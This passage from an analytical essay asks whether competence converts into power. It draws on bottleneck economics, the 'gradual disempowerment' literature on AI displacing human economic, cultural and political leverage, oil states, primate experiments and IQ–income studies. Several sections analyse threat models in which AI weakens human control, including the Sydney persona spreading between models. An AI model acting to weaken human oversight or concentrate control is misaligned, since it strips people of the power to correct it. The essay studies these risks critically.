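Even free and perfect AI labour speeds up only the steps it can do. Suppose a firm takes ten weeks to finish a bridge design, eight for the drawings and two for a safety inspection. If AI makes the drawings instantly, the design still takes two weeks, so the whole process is only five times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster,

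$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s} \le \frac{1}{1-f}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. With f = 0.8, AI that draws ten times faster than people makes the whole process 3.6 times faster. AI that draws a thousand times faster than people makes the process only 4.98 times faster. Past a certain point, more competence at the same task adds almost nothing to the overall speed.

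The limit rises steeply as AI takes over more steps, from 5 at f = 0.8 to 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. So AI's improvement at one step may have little effect on the whole process until AI takes over the last few steps, when the effect becomes very large. The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another and that nobody redesigns the process. But a firm might use a standard bridge design that needs only one inspection for a hundred sites.

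The gain at a bottleneck goes to whoever can hold up the remaining step. Before AI, the firm finished one design every ten weeks, so it lost a tenth of a design if the bridge inspector went on strike for a week. It now finishes one every two weeks, so it would lose half a design. The inspector's power to refuse has become five times as valuable, even though the inspector's skill has not changed. This holds only if the firm cannot hire another inspector. If ten inspectors competed for the work, they would be in the same position as the ten experts, and the firm would keep most of the benefit.

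A valuable bottleneck also gives other people a reason to remove it. People whose bargaining power rests on a legal requirement can lose that power when the law changes, and Carvalho expects governments that want to keep up with China to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and privacy. He also notes that OpenAI was planning its own chip, which would make it less dependent on suppliers.

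In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), wages rise at first as the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero, then collapse before automation is complete. The bottleneck argument helps explain the rise, since human work becomes more valuable while the rest of production still needs it. Wages collapse near the end because too many people compete for the few tasks left. If the model is right, rising wages are poor evidence that people will keep their bargaining power.

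### When people have nothing to withhold

The licence example also shows how competence can take power from others. If an AI company offers a system that does the same work as the experts, the licence-holder can choose between the company and the experts' union, as with two experts, so the union's share falls from 50 to 16.7. If the licence-holder buys the system outright, it can earn the 100 alone, so the union gets nothing. The experts are as skilled as before, but organising no longer helps them.

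Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies, arguing that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because they cannot run without people. People exercise some control explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Much of their control is implicit, because a government or company that depends on people has to keep them fed, educated and fairly cooperative. AI that replaced people would weaken both kinds of control, even if every AI system did its job as instructed and none sought power.

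Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. Coffee is easy to buy because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers have wages to spend. If AI did the work, the money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI, since a company that insisted on human oversight would lose to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take over.

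AI could disempower people economically in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps on income from shares or state payments, but have a shrinking part in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. This second outcome assumes that many people have only their labour to sell, because anyone who owned land would profit from its rising price.

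Labour's share of income stayed stable for a century while mechanisation replaced an enormous amount of work, which is evidence against a quick collapse. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may take over those as well. The outcome then depends on how complete the replacement is. The bottleneck argument implies that people who keep even a small share of necessary work can still demand a lot, if nobody can work around them. Employment figures so far show nothing close to complete replacement.

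In the same account, culture depends on people to carry it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write stories and keep people company, and in future they may pass ideas to each other without human readers. One small precedent is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers reported them, so the character entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies then adopted it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the case is only weak evidence that culture can spread without them.

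Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a culture can flourish while losing influence. Many Indigenous peoples in North America have better tools for making and sharing their art than ever before, yet they remain marginal in the countries where they live.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. If AI generated the tax revenue, watched the streets and drafted the laws, a government could ignore public anger much more easily. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on what to pass and even on what existing law meant. This part of the argument matters most for power-over, because a government that no longer needs people can still give them orders.

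One remedy is to have one institution correct another. For example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would move the problem from the economy to politics. Citizens who once financed the state would depend on it for their living, so the state would gain leverage over them as they lost theirs over it. That seems right, but it shows that an income from the state doesn't replace political power, not that people should refuse the income.

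### Carvalho's elite

Carvalho describes a similar loss of dependence but expects a small human elite to gain from it. He compares this elite with feudal lords, who lived off other people's labour but constantly needed those people. A lord relied on a steward to manage the estate, a clerk to keep the accounts, and a blacksmith, a butcher and many others. The lord also owed the peasants protection. A rich family with advanced robots would need none of these people. It could convert its car factory to build household robots, use them to grow its own food, and hardly buy or sell anything. The state would then have few transactions to tax.

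Such an elite would have no material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income for everyone else, and it would be better equipped to deal with protest. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest, and that the purchases helped to quell it. This research provides some of the few hard data in his account, but it concerns officials using a narrow tool against citizens, and no AI system gained power.

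Carvalho adds that AI may overtake people partly because people get worse. In 2023 Google DeepMind's programming system went from matching the median entrant in coding contests to beating 85% of entrants. A student who hears this may decide not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the unchanged system might beat 95% of the next generation. Children would also have fewer skilled adults to learn from. The 95% figure is an illustration, and it is just as easy to imagine students learning faster with AI. Carvalho notes that Go players improved by studying the program that had beaten them.

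Carvalho presents all this as a worst case, a "tail risk", and it depends on elites acting together with little concern for anyone else. He and Kulveit and colleagues agree on how most people lose influence but differ on whether anybody keeps it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that all humans losing power, with AI that does what people ask, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with bad aims. It argues that competition may push a company's owners to hand decisions to AI, but that they have selfish reasons to stop before they lose the company. The factor of ten is only a guess. The point about self-interest is good, but it fails if owners cannot tell that they are losing control, or if stopping would bankrupt them first.

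### Oil states

Governments that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing example of states that have little need for their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues, citing a 1987 book by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, argue that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that rulers can use oil money to keep the army and the leading families loyal. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

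*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have used oil money to give their citizens free schools and health care, although neither lets them vote out the ruler. The Gulf monarchies therefore fit relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. They are also some evidence that a government may keep people comfortable even when it doesn't need their work, perhaps because this is a cheap way to prevent unrest.

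It is harder to show that oil money causes authoritarian rule. Many oil states were autocracies before they sold any oil, and political scientists still disagree about how much difference the money made. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries that adopt AI now would resemble Norway in already being established democracies. But Norway still taxed wages and needed its workers, so its example does not show that democracy can survive once a state no longer needs workers or taxes on their wages.

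Oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, so in that respect they understate how much AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people. They may also overstate it, because oil gives the state a single source of money that is easy to seize, while many companies and households might own AI. The comparison supports the claim that governments respond less to people they do not depend on, but we can't use it to estimate how strong the effect would be in a country with long-established elections and courts.

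### Why elites shared the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), whose explanation Carvalho adopts, argue that European elites extended the franchise to prevent revolution. Strikes and riots threatened their safety and their factories. The vote gave workers a lasting say, whereas elites could easily have broken a promise of better treatment once the unrest ended. On this explanation, AI removes much of the reason for sharing power, since robots do not strike and surveillance makes revolt harder.

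Other economists, whom Carvalho also cites, stress competition within the elite. One faction may want more people to vote because it expects their support against another faction. That motive does not depend on workers being useful in a factory. If it is the main motive, voters could remain valuable to rival politicians in an automated economy, as long as the rich stayed divided and votes were counted honestly. Carvalho fears that AI could unite the elite's interests and remove this protection as well.

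Both explanations concern why elites granted the vote. Voters can punish a party that tries to take it away, so even if the threat of revolt explains the reforms of the nineteenth century, the end of that threat would not automatically reverse them.

Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse, which takes some freedom to leave, organise or fight. Athenian slave owners badly needed their slaves, but that did not give the slaves rights. This is a counterexample to what David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview, that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Workers in modern democracies are needed and also have the freedom to refuse. AI directly threatens their usefulness, but it threatens their freedom only if governments use it for repression.

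### Legal title to the machines

The simplest reply to all this is that people would still own things, as Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In a society under law, people who could no longer sell their labour could still have land, businesses and investments to trade with AI systems. Retired people already live comfortably this way. In the earlier example, the licence-holder had no skill but took most of the gain, and humanity as a whole would move from the expert's position to the licence-holder's.

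Barnett's reply is far less reassuring for the many people who own very little than for those who own capital. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that an American retirement account could not invest directly in the AI company xAI, but the sultan of Oman could. With full automation, poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to make their workers more productive by importing machines and know-how. Trammell concludes that, unless the rich become unusually generous, only a steep worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

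Even among owners, control may not match the share owned. Carvalho gives the example of an investor who buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten smaller companies, and each of those buys 51% of ten smaller ones. Carvalho calculates that the investor controls firms worth $300 billion with a right to only about 30% of their profits. The other shareholders have a right to the rest, but the investor can outvote them on everything. An AI system that managed a company for inattentive shareholders might have a similar advantage, although the shareholders could still dismiss it.

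Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital would let people live off the work of AI indefinitely. He compares capital owners to the feudal aristocracy, who had most of the wealth and political influence at the start of the Industrial Revolution but became less important as merchants and manufacturers rose. The comparison has a weakness, because the aristocracy owned land when factories were becoming more valuable, while the owners of AI companies would own the assets that were gaining value. They would lose influence the way the landowners did only if AI systems acquired property of their own or the owners stopped making the decisions.

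*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell, takes this last possibility further and asks why humans should keep ownership at all in a world where AI does everything. Property lasts only while courts and police enforce it. If AI systems also ran the courts and police, human owners would depend on those systems to keep their property. The objection is serious, but it assumes that people have already handed control of the state to AI, so it cannot explain how that handover would start.

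### Votes without work

Voters would keep their legal rights too. According to *How to Count AIs*, the remedy for most kinds of disempowerment is political, because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. A majority that had lost its jobs would have a strong motive to use those powers, and the time to do so.

Duvenaud answers that such people could exert influence only through activism. In his view, governments would come to see them as a cost, and democracies that supported them might fall behind countries that restricted civil liberties. He may well be right that competition would put pressure on democracies to cut this support. But a democracy with highly productive AI could afford a great deal of support before it fell behind, so the size of the disadvantage matters, and nobody has measured it.

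Most pensioners do not work, but they can vote, which gives them some political influence. In Britain's 2017 election, the governing Conservatives planned to make more older people pay for social care out of the value of their homes. According to an article in *The Political Quarterly*, the prospect of such a tax contributed to Theresa May losing her parliamentary majority. The article adds that older voters defend their interests best on single issues like this, and that their views on economic policy in general are less predictable.

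Pensioners disprove the simple claim that political influence follows individual output, but their example leaves open what would happen to a whole population that produced nothing. Pensioners live in a society that needs workers. Most younger voters expect to draw a pension and have parents who already do, so a government that cancelled pensions would anger the people who pay its taxes. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose the support of these taxpayers.

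The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says its feedback loops all make the problem worse. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it, and an expectation of mass unemployment could likewise produce strikes or new laws before AI had replaced many workers. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against it. Neither side has shown whether resistance or corporate influence would be stronger.

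*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes reversible from permanent losses of power. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. A country that has closed its training colleges and lost the last people who knew how to run its tax office is in a much weaker position than a firm that has delegated a task but could rehire its old staff next month.

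This makes timing important. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The licence example supports this advice, because the united experts can ask for 50 only until an AI company offers a system that does their work. Their share then falls to 16.7, even if the licence-holder has not bought the system. Experts who negotiated in time would still need an agreement that the licence-holder could not break later. Nineteenth-century workers had the same problem with promises of better treatment.

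## Animals: skill without rule, and skill that earns favours

Workers and companies can bargain over a gain partly because courts enforce their agreements. Animals have no courts, so a monkey with a useful skill has to rely on how much the others want what it provides. Biologists have tested how much an animal gains from this by giving one member of a group a skill the rest lacked. A few animals can also do things that most people can't, but none has gained influence over people that way.

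### Feats of memory

*A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes a 2007 study in which the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa compared chimpanzees with people in a memory game. The numerals 1 to 9 appeared briefly at scattered places on a touchscreen, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. One chimpanzee did this better than the people.

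The researchers had trained that chimpanzee for the task, so its lead came partly from practice, and people who have since practised the game have largely caught up. The game also tests the ability to put numerals in order. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, which included two-digit numerals, chimpanzees did worse when there were more numerals, even if the numerals were left uncovered. Some of their errors therefore came from trouble ordering the numerals, and a fair memory score has to subtract those errors.

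Birds that store food are a stronger example of animals outperforming us. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and finds many of them again months later, which few people could do without a map.

The nutcracker's memory gives it power-to, since it gets the bird through the winter, but people need neither the seeds nor the bird. The chimpanzee had something researchers wanted, and they would have lost some data if it had refused to play. But they controlled the food and the timing of the tests, and they could have trained another chimpanzee. Its skill had no buyers outside the laboratory, because anyone who needs to remember nine numerals can write them down.

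### Elephants, gnats and shared knowledge

Comparisons between species do not show control rising steadily with intelligence either. Grace observes that elephants do not rule gnats and do not obviously have more control over their environment than gnats do. The claim about control is debatable, because elephants push over trees and dig for water. The claim about ruling proves little, since the two species hardly compete for anything and elephants would gain nothing by ruling gnats. Leopards and chimpanzees would make a better test. Leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are much better at solving problems.

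Someone who takes the gorilla problem seriously can accept all this and reply that humans crossed a threshold no other species has reached. Grace's example of Alice and Bob suggests that the threshold was the ability to build up shared knowledge. Without that ability, she writes, human intelligence would yield "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". On her account, humans without their culture are much like other animals.

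Other animals do learn from one another, though. According to de Waal and Bonnie (2009), the Japanese anthropologist Kinji Imanishi suggested in a 1952 essay that animals might have culture. He proposed that a group has a culture if its members learn from each other and come to behave differently from other groups. Within a few years, observers on Koshima island saw macaques washing sweet potatoes, a habit that fitted his definition.

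By that definition culture is not uniquely human, but humans accumulate more of it. Washing a potato is a single trick that a clever monkey could discover alone, whereas nobody could invent a bicycle without centuries of earlier work on wheels, metals and rubber. We can't infer from the human precedent how large such a stock of knowledge must be before it brings control over other species.

### The macaque that could work three levers

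Skill does benefit an animal within its group. In *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, Stammbach (1988) studied a colony of long-tailed macaques. He first made sure that every monkey could get food from a machine by pulling one lever. He then divided the colony into subgroups and trained eight low-ranking monkeys, one per experiment, to pull three levers in the correct order. Each of these specialists produced food for itself and for the others.

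In the first part of each trial, the machine worked, and Stammbach watched how the others behaved towards the specialist at the food. In the second part, the machine was off, so he could see whether they treated the specialist differently when there was nothing to eat.

At first the high-ranking monkeys chased the specialist away from the food. This was self-defeating, because no other monkey could work the levers, and over the trials they began to hold back. Soon they could sit near the specialist while it produced food. Some monkeys followed it to the machine or even ran ahead of it, so they had evidently learned to predict what it would do. Others groomed it more and stayed close to it even when the machine was off. Where grooming or closeness increased, the increase mostly correlated with how much food the other monkey had obtained.

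Stammbach examined 55 relationships between a specialist and another monkey, and only seven showed all the changes he had predicted. The specialists gained tolerance and some attention, and higher-ranking monkeys learned not to disturb them while they worked, but the specialists remained subordinate.

### One container, then two

Two decades later, Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, asked what happens when a second animal acquires the same ability. They studied two groups of wild vervet monkeys in a South African nature reserve and measured how much grooming the skilled monkeys received. A monkey that grooms another has less time to find food and watch for predators. In return it may get grooming, help in a fight or permission to handle an infant.

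*Monkeynomics* (Yong, 2009) describes the procedure. After seven months of observation, the team set out a container with five pieces of apple visible behind a plastic mesh. In each group, they trained one low-ranking female to open it by touching the lid. This took no special dexterity, since a researcher released the lid by remote control when she touched it. The experiment therefore tested the value of being the only one who could provide the apples, an advantage that can come from holding a licence as much as from expertise.

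Before the experiment, this female spent much more time grooming others than they spent grooming her. Once she could open the container, the balance reversed. Fruteau and colleagues recorded grooming in the hour after each opening, when the food was already available, so the others were not simply grooming her to get her to open it.

The team then added a second container, which only another low-ranking female could open. The second female began to receive more grooming. The first female's grooming ratio (grooming received against grooming given) dropped about halfway back towards its original level, according to Noë's project page *Vervet monkeys* (2021). If the ratio had risen from 1 to 3, for example, it would have fallen to 2. Some accounts say less exactly that her value halved, which would be a larger loss.

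This resembles the licence example, in which a second expert reduces what the first can get, but competition may not be the cause. Yong also reports that the team divided the apples between the two containers. Each female now provided only part of the food, so her value to the group would have fallen even if the two had never competed. The experiment is convincing evidence that grooming depends on what a monkey can provide, but weaker evidence that competition between providers reduces it. A cleaner test would let either female open the same full container, so that the group needed only one of them.

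The monkeys' rate of exchange adjusted even though none of them could promise anything in advance. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, argue that being able to choose another partner can sustain many kinds of trade without contracts, even where cheating is possible. A vervet can also stop grooming whenever it likes, which Yong compares to a continuous negotiation.

### Making dominant monkeys wait

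A monkey can receive plenty of grooming as a favour without changing how others behave around food. A further experiment came closer to showing power over others. In *Vervet monkeys solve a multi-player 'forbidden-circle' game by queuing to learn restraint*, Fruteau, van Damme and Noë (2013) again trained a low-ranking female in each of three groups to open a container with a large amount of food. She opened it only if every monkey that ranked above her stayed outside an imaginary circle around it. According to *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, the circle had a radius of roughly 10 metres, and the three females had three, five and eight monkeys ranked above them.

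This was difficult for the higher-ranking monkeys, because any one of them could spoil the arrangement for everyone by coming too close. They learned one at a time to keep away, starting with the highest in rank. Those who had learned had to wait while the next one learned by trial and error, and the researchers saw no sign that high-ranking monkeys policed the rest. Once all of them held back from the start, the female opened the container almost immediately.

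In Dahl's terms, she had power over them, since they stayed away only because she would otherwise leave the container shut. She need not have intended this, because Dahl measures power only by how much her behaviour changes theirs. She may simply have been afraid to go near food with a stronger monkey beside it.

The female's skill gave her some control over higher-ranking monkeys but did not give her their rank. She controlled only where a few monkeys stood while one container was shut. Once it was open, the high-ranking monkeys could still eat most of the food, and the order in which they learned to wait followed the existing hierarchy.

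The other vervets could have taken the apples from the female by force, but not her ability to open the lid. *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* uses "leverage" to mean bargaining power that comes from having something others cannot take by force. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People typically offer about 40% and reject offers below 20%, although this varies considerably between cultures. A player with something to fall back on is more likely to refuse and asks for more. The female vervet and the rest of her group could all fall back on ordinary foraging, which limits how much any of them would concede for a few pieces of apple.

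Joint work does not necessarily weaken a hierarchy either. Pansini (2011), in *Induced Cooperation to Access a Shareable Reward Increases the Hierarchical Segregation*, gave wild vervets containers that at least two monkeys had to operate together. The monkeys seldom worked with anyone but their preferred partners. Their social network had been fairly even before the experiment, but cooperation left it more divided by rank.

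### Eating without paying

The vervets' rewards depended on the group they lived in, and the same kind of skill brought much less to Guinea baboons. Guinea baboons live in units of one adult male with one or more females and their young, and several units form a party. In *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, O'Hearn and colleagues (2025) gave one male in each of three parties, two wild and one in a zoo, sole control of a box of peanuts. They observed the three males for a total of 554 hours before, during and after the period with the box.

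Ninety-three baboons were nearby when a male operated the box, and 43 of them ate from it. Only 13 groomed him, all females in his own unit. But in the researchers' statistical model, about an extra hour of feeding went with a rise in a female's grooming of the male from 1.6% to 17.7% of the time the researchers watched him. The females also fought more around him, mostly with each other, and conflicts rose from 0.11 to 0.39 an hour. One or two favoured females in each unit accounted for most of the effect.

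Baboons from outside the unit did 42% of the feeding and gave him almost nothing in return. Adult males from his group did most of this feeding and were among the heaviest eaters. They did not approach him more often or begin to group around him in other ways, apparently because long-standing bonds between the males already gave them access to food. He could open the box, but could not or did not keep them away from the food inside. A skilled person gets little in return from people who can enjoy the results without his consent, however much they benefit.

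When O'Hearn and colleagues removed the box, the females' grooming and fighting returned to their earlier levels, and the females who had increased their grooming fastest also reduced it fastest. They seem to have responded to the peanuts they got from the male, without forming a general opinion of his ability. O'Hearn and colleagues acknowledge that the females may instead have credited him with a skill, but only at operating that box.

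People behave differently from the baboons. Children as young as four draw broad conclusions about a person from one display of competence, and adults may trust a successful entrepreneur's views on education or war. A human expert can therefore gain influence well outside their skill and keep it after the skill stops being useful. The baboon experiment is a poor guide to that kind of reputation, which may matter a great deal when people decide how far to trust a machine.

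Even a natural and valuable skill may not change a baboon's social position. Female Guinea baboons do not prefer males who are better at catching or sharing meat, according to AlphaGalileo's *When meat doesn’t matter*. This is surprising because the females can choose their mates freely, as *Meat Acquisition Skill and Male Reproductive Success in Guinea Baboons* explains, and meat contains nutrients that are otherwise rare in their diet.

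### Old females as leaders

Elephants and killer whales may be a better example of knowledge that brings influence. Older females often lead their families, and biologists usually attribute this to their memory of where to find water or salmon in a bad year. Such a leader influences where the whole family goes without needing to threaten anyone, since the others do better by following her. Her influence starts to become power-over only if they would otherwise go elsewhere.

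It is hard to know how much of older females' influence comes from knowledge, because in many species the oldest females are also the most dominant, and dominant animals calm a group by intervening in fights. For instance, captive rhesus macaques from families with a living matriarch suffer fewer wounds than those from families without one, which could be due to her experience or her rank. Experienced females of low rank would provide a better test, because if others followed them in a drought, knowledge would be the likelier reason.

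### Working horses

The experiments with monkeys involved small amounts of food, but horses were once essential to whole economies. In the nineteenth century they ploughed fields and pulled trams, fire engines and delivery carts. In the autumn of 1872 an epidemic of horse flu spread across North America and stopped much of the traffic in its cities, and in some places men pulled the carts.

The epidemic had the same effect on trade as a general strike, but the horses gained nothing from it. They could not bargain for shorter hours before returning to work, and they went back as soon as they were well. A single horse could refuse to move, but its owner could beat it, sell it or harness another. Owners also controlled the supply of future workers by deciding which horses would breed.

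Owners took some care of their horses because they needed them, and a starving horse cannot pull a plough. This supports part of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that those in charge look after the people they depend on. It also shows that such care may be slight when the worker cannot leave or organise, and that it can easily end. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The horses were no worse at their work, but tractors and lorries did it more cheaply, so owners stopped replacing the animals that died.

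People in the United States keep several million horses today, mostly for riding, racing and shows. The number now depends on how much people enjoy keeping them. Workers facing a cheaper substitute have protections that horses never had, including votes, savings and foresight, so the fall in the number of horses does not show what will happen to people.

The animal evidence also cannot predict how AI systems will fare. AI systems can read a contract or persuade a neighbour to take their side, which a horse could not, so animals may understate what a skilled system could obtain. In other respects they overstate it, because a model is much easier to copy than a trained vervet. The vervet also received the grooming herself, whereas the rewards for a model's work may go to others.

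## People: how far intelligence predicts income, wealth and office

People can keep what a skill earns them more securely than vervets can, because they have bank accounts, contracts and fixed terms of office. Armies, schools and employers have given intelligence tests to millions of people, and researchers have compared the scores with those people's later income and wealth, and with who won elections.

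These tests include verbal, arithmetical and visual problems. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, so the combined score, or IQ, is a fair measure of broad competence, at least on problems that can be set on paper. The average is set at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

### Schooling, jobs and pay

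The largest summary is Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015), which gives the results of a meta-analysis he published in 2007. The meta-analysis statistically pooled earlier studies that followed people over time.

| Outcome in adulthood | Correlation with intelligence | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 59 | 84,828 |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 45 | 72,290 |
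| Income | 0.20 | 31 | 58,758 |

A correlation of 0 means neither measure helps predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means each predicts the other exactly. At a correlation of 0.2, someone with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above average, has an expected income 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations above average, which is more than about 73% of people earn. Individual incomes vary widely around this, because intelligence accounts for only 0.2², or 4%, of the variance in income. If both measures follow a normal curve, about 27% of people with an IQ of 145 earn less than the average person.

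Even four per cent affects who reaches the top. On the same assumptions, somebody with an IQ of 130 has only a 2.5% chance of being among the top 1% of earners, but that is nearly three times the 0.9% chance of somebody with an IQ of 100.

The earlier example of a ruler over a million people assumed a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and power. A much higher correlation would still seldom put the most intelligent person in charge:

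| Correlation | Variance accounted for | Ruler's expected IQ | People in the million above that IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 115 | about 164,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 137 | about 7,100 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 159 | about 45 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 170 | 1 or 2 |

Intelligence seems to help much more with doing a job than with getting other people to agree to something, and nobody has found a correlation near 0.8 between intelligence and anything resembling power. In the other meta-analyses that Strenze collects, intelligence correlates at 0.53 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.10 with popularity within a group, and 0.07 with success in negotiation. Different teams produced these numbers with different methods, so small gaps between them mean little.

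Other factors don't predict income well either. Strenze lists correlations with income of 0.29 for education, 0.20 for parents' income, 0.10 for extroversion and 0.07 for conscientiousness. By this measure, intelligence and education each predict income about as well as parents' income does.

Strenze distinguishes three explanations for the link between test scores and success. Intelligence may help people solve the problems of everyday life and work. A privileged childhood may raise both test scores and income. Or high scores may themselves help people succeed, because colleges and employers use tests to select people. Intelligence still predicts success when researchers compare people whose parents had similar education, jobs and income, so privilege can't be the whole explanation. Parental background also matters among people with equal scores. Direct evidence on the third explanation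 is scarce.

The strength of the link also changes with the society. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* reports this trend among Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1991. Because the link between intelligence and success is not fixed, we can't assume it would be the same for a new kind of worker.

### Income without wealth

Grace supports her doubts about intelligence by reporting that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This range almost certainly goes back to Jay Zagorsky's *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), which used a survey that had interviewed the same Americans repeatedly since 1979. According to Ohio State University's press release on the study, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), each IQ point was associated with $202 to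 $616 more income a year. Thirty points come to between $6,060 and $18,480, which is rounded in the release to the range Grace gives. The lower figure in the paper's abstract is $234 a point, which would raise the bottom of the range to about $7,000.

A sample of 7,403 people in their mid-forties had taken the US military's aptitude test when they were young. According to a Macmillan textbook, the simple correlation between their scores and their incomes was 0.30, somewhat higher than Strenze's pooled figure.

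Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. People with higher scores also did not consistently have less financial trouble. The share who had borrowed up to the limit on a credit card was 7.7% at an IQ of 75 or below, 12.1% at 90, 5.4% at 115 and 6% above 125. Zagorsky suspected that people with high scores save less of what they earn, but he could not confirm or rule this out with his data.

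He told the university that IQ has "really no relationship to your wealth", which is too strong. He compared people in similar circumstances. If those circumstances included schooling or income, the comparison excluded some of the main ways intelligence could make somebody rich. The survey also can't measure the effect on great fortunes, because a random sample of 7,403 people would include, on average, less than one person from the richest 0.01%. It suggests that people often don't turn a higher salary into lasting wealth, even when they are free to save all of it.

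### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

The best records on high pay come from the Nordic countries, where the armed forces tested most young men. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the scores of 59,000 Swedish conscripts with their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

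Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this, because they think family background and early luck count for more at the top. They built on a mathematical model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. Each simulated person succeeds or fails repeatedly, and every success makes the next one more likely. Good luck helps moderately skilled people much more than the most skilled, who already succeed often and have little room to gain. There are so many moderately skilled people that those who were lucky early on fill most of the places at the top.

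A similar simulation, *Talent vs Luck* (2018), started everyone with 10 units of capital. The most talented person in each run ended with 63 on average, and people of ordinary talent ended with 33. But the richest person was more likely to be moderately talented than highly talented. Simulations like these show only that luck could produce the Swedish pattern.

The plateau found in Sweden does not appear in Finland or Norway. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö used records on more than 350,000 men in each country and found that ability rises fastest at the very top of the earnings scale. According to Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above men with median earnings, and hardly any of them had very low scores. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft of the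 Finnish part, calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review of research on children's abilities, cites two other analyses of Swedish conscripts in which the link between ability and earnings was fairly stable across the distribution. The plateau therefore can't be safely assumed to hold in general, even in Sweden.

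Finnish men in the top 1% of earnings had an average score around the 80th percentile, and about one in five men score that high. Only 29% of these top earners were in the highest of the army's nine bands. These figures don't support a claim as strong as that of the economist Tyler Cowen, who compares the Nordic result with his view that the top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. The Finnish statistics office also replaces each wage in the top 1% with the median for that group, so researchers can't use these records to distinguish a well-paid surgeon from a billionaire.

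The top 1% of earners have similar average intelligence in all three countries. They score closer to one standard deviation above the population average, whereas a straight-line correlation of 0.2 would put them only about half a standard deviation above it. The pooled correlation of 0.2 probably understates the link for men in mid-career, perhaps because a single year's income is partly chance and the Nordic studies averaged earnings over several years.

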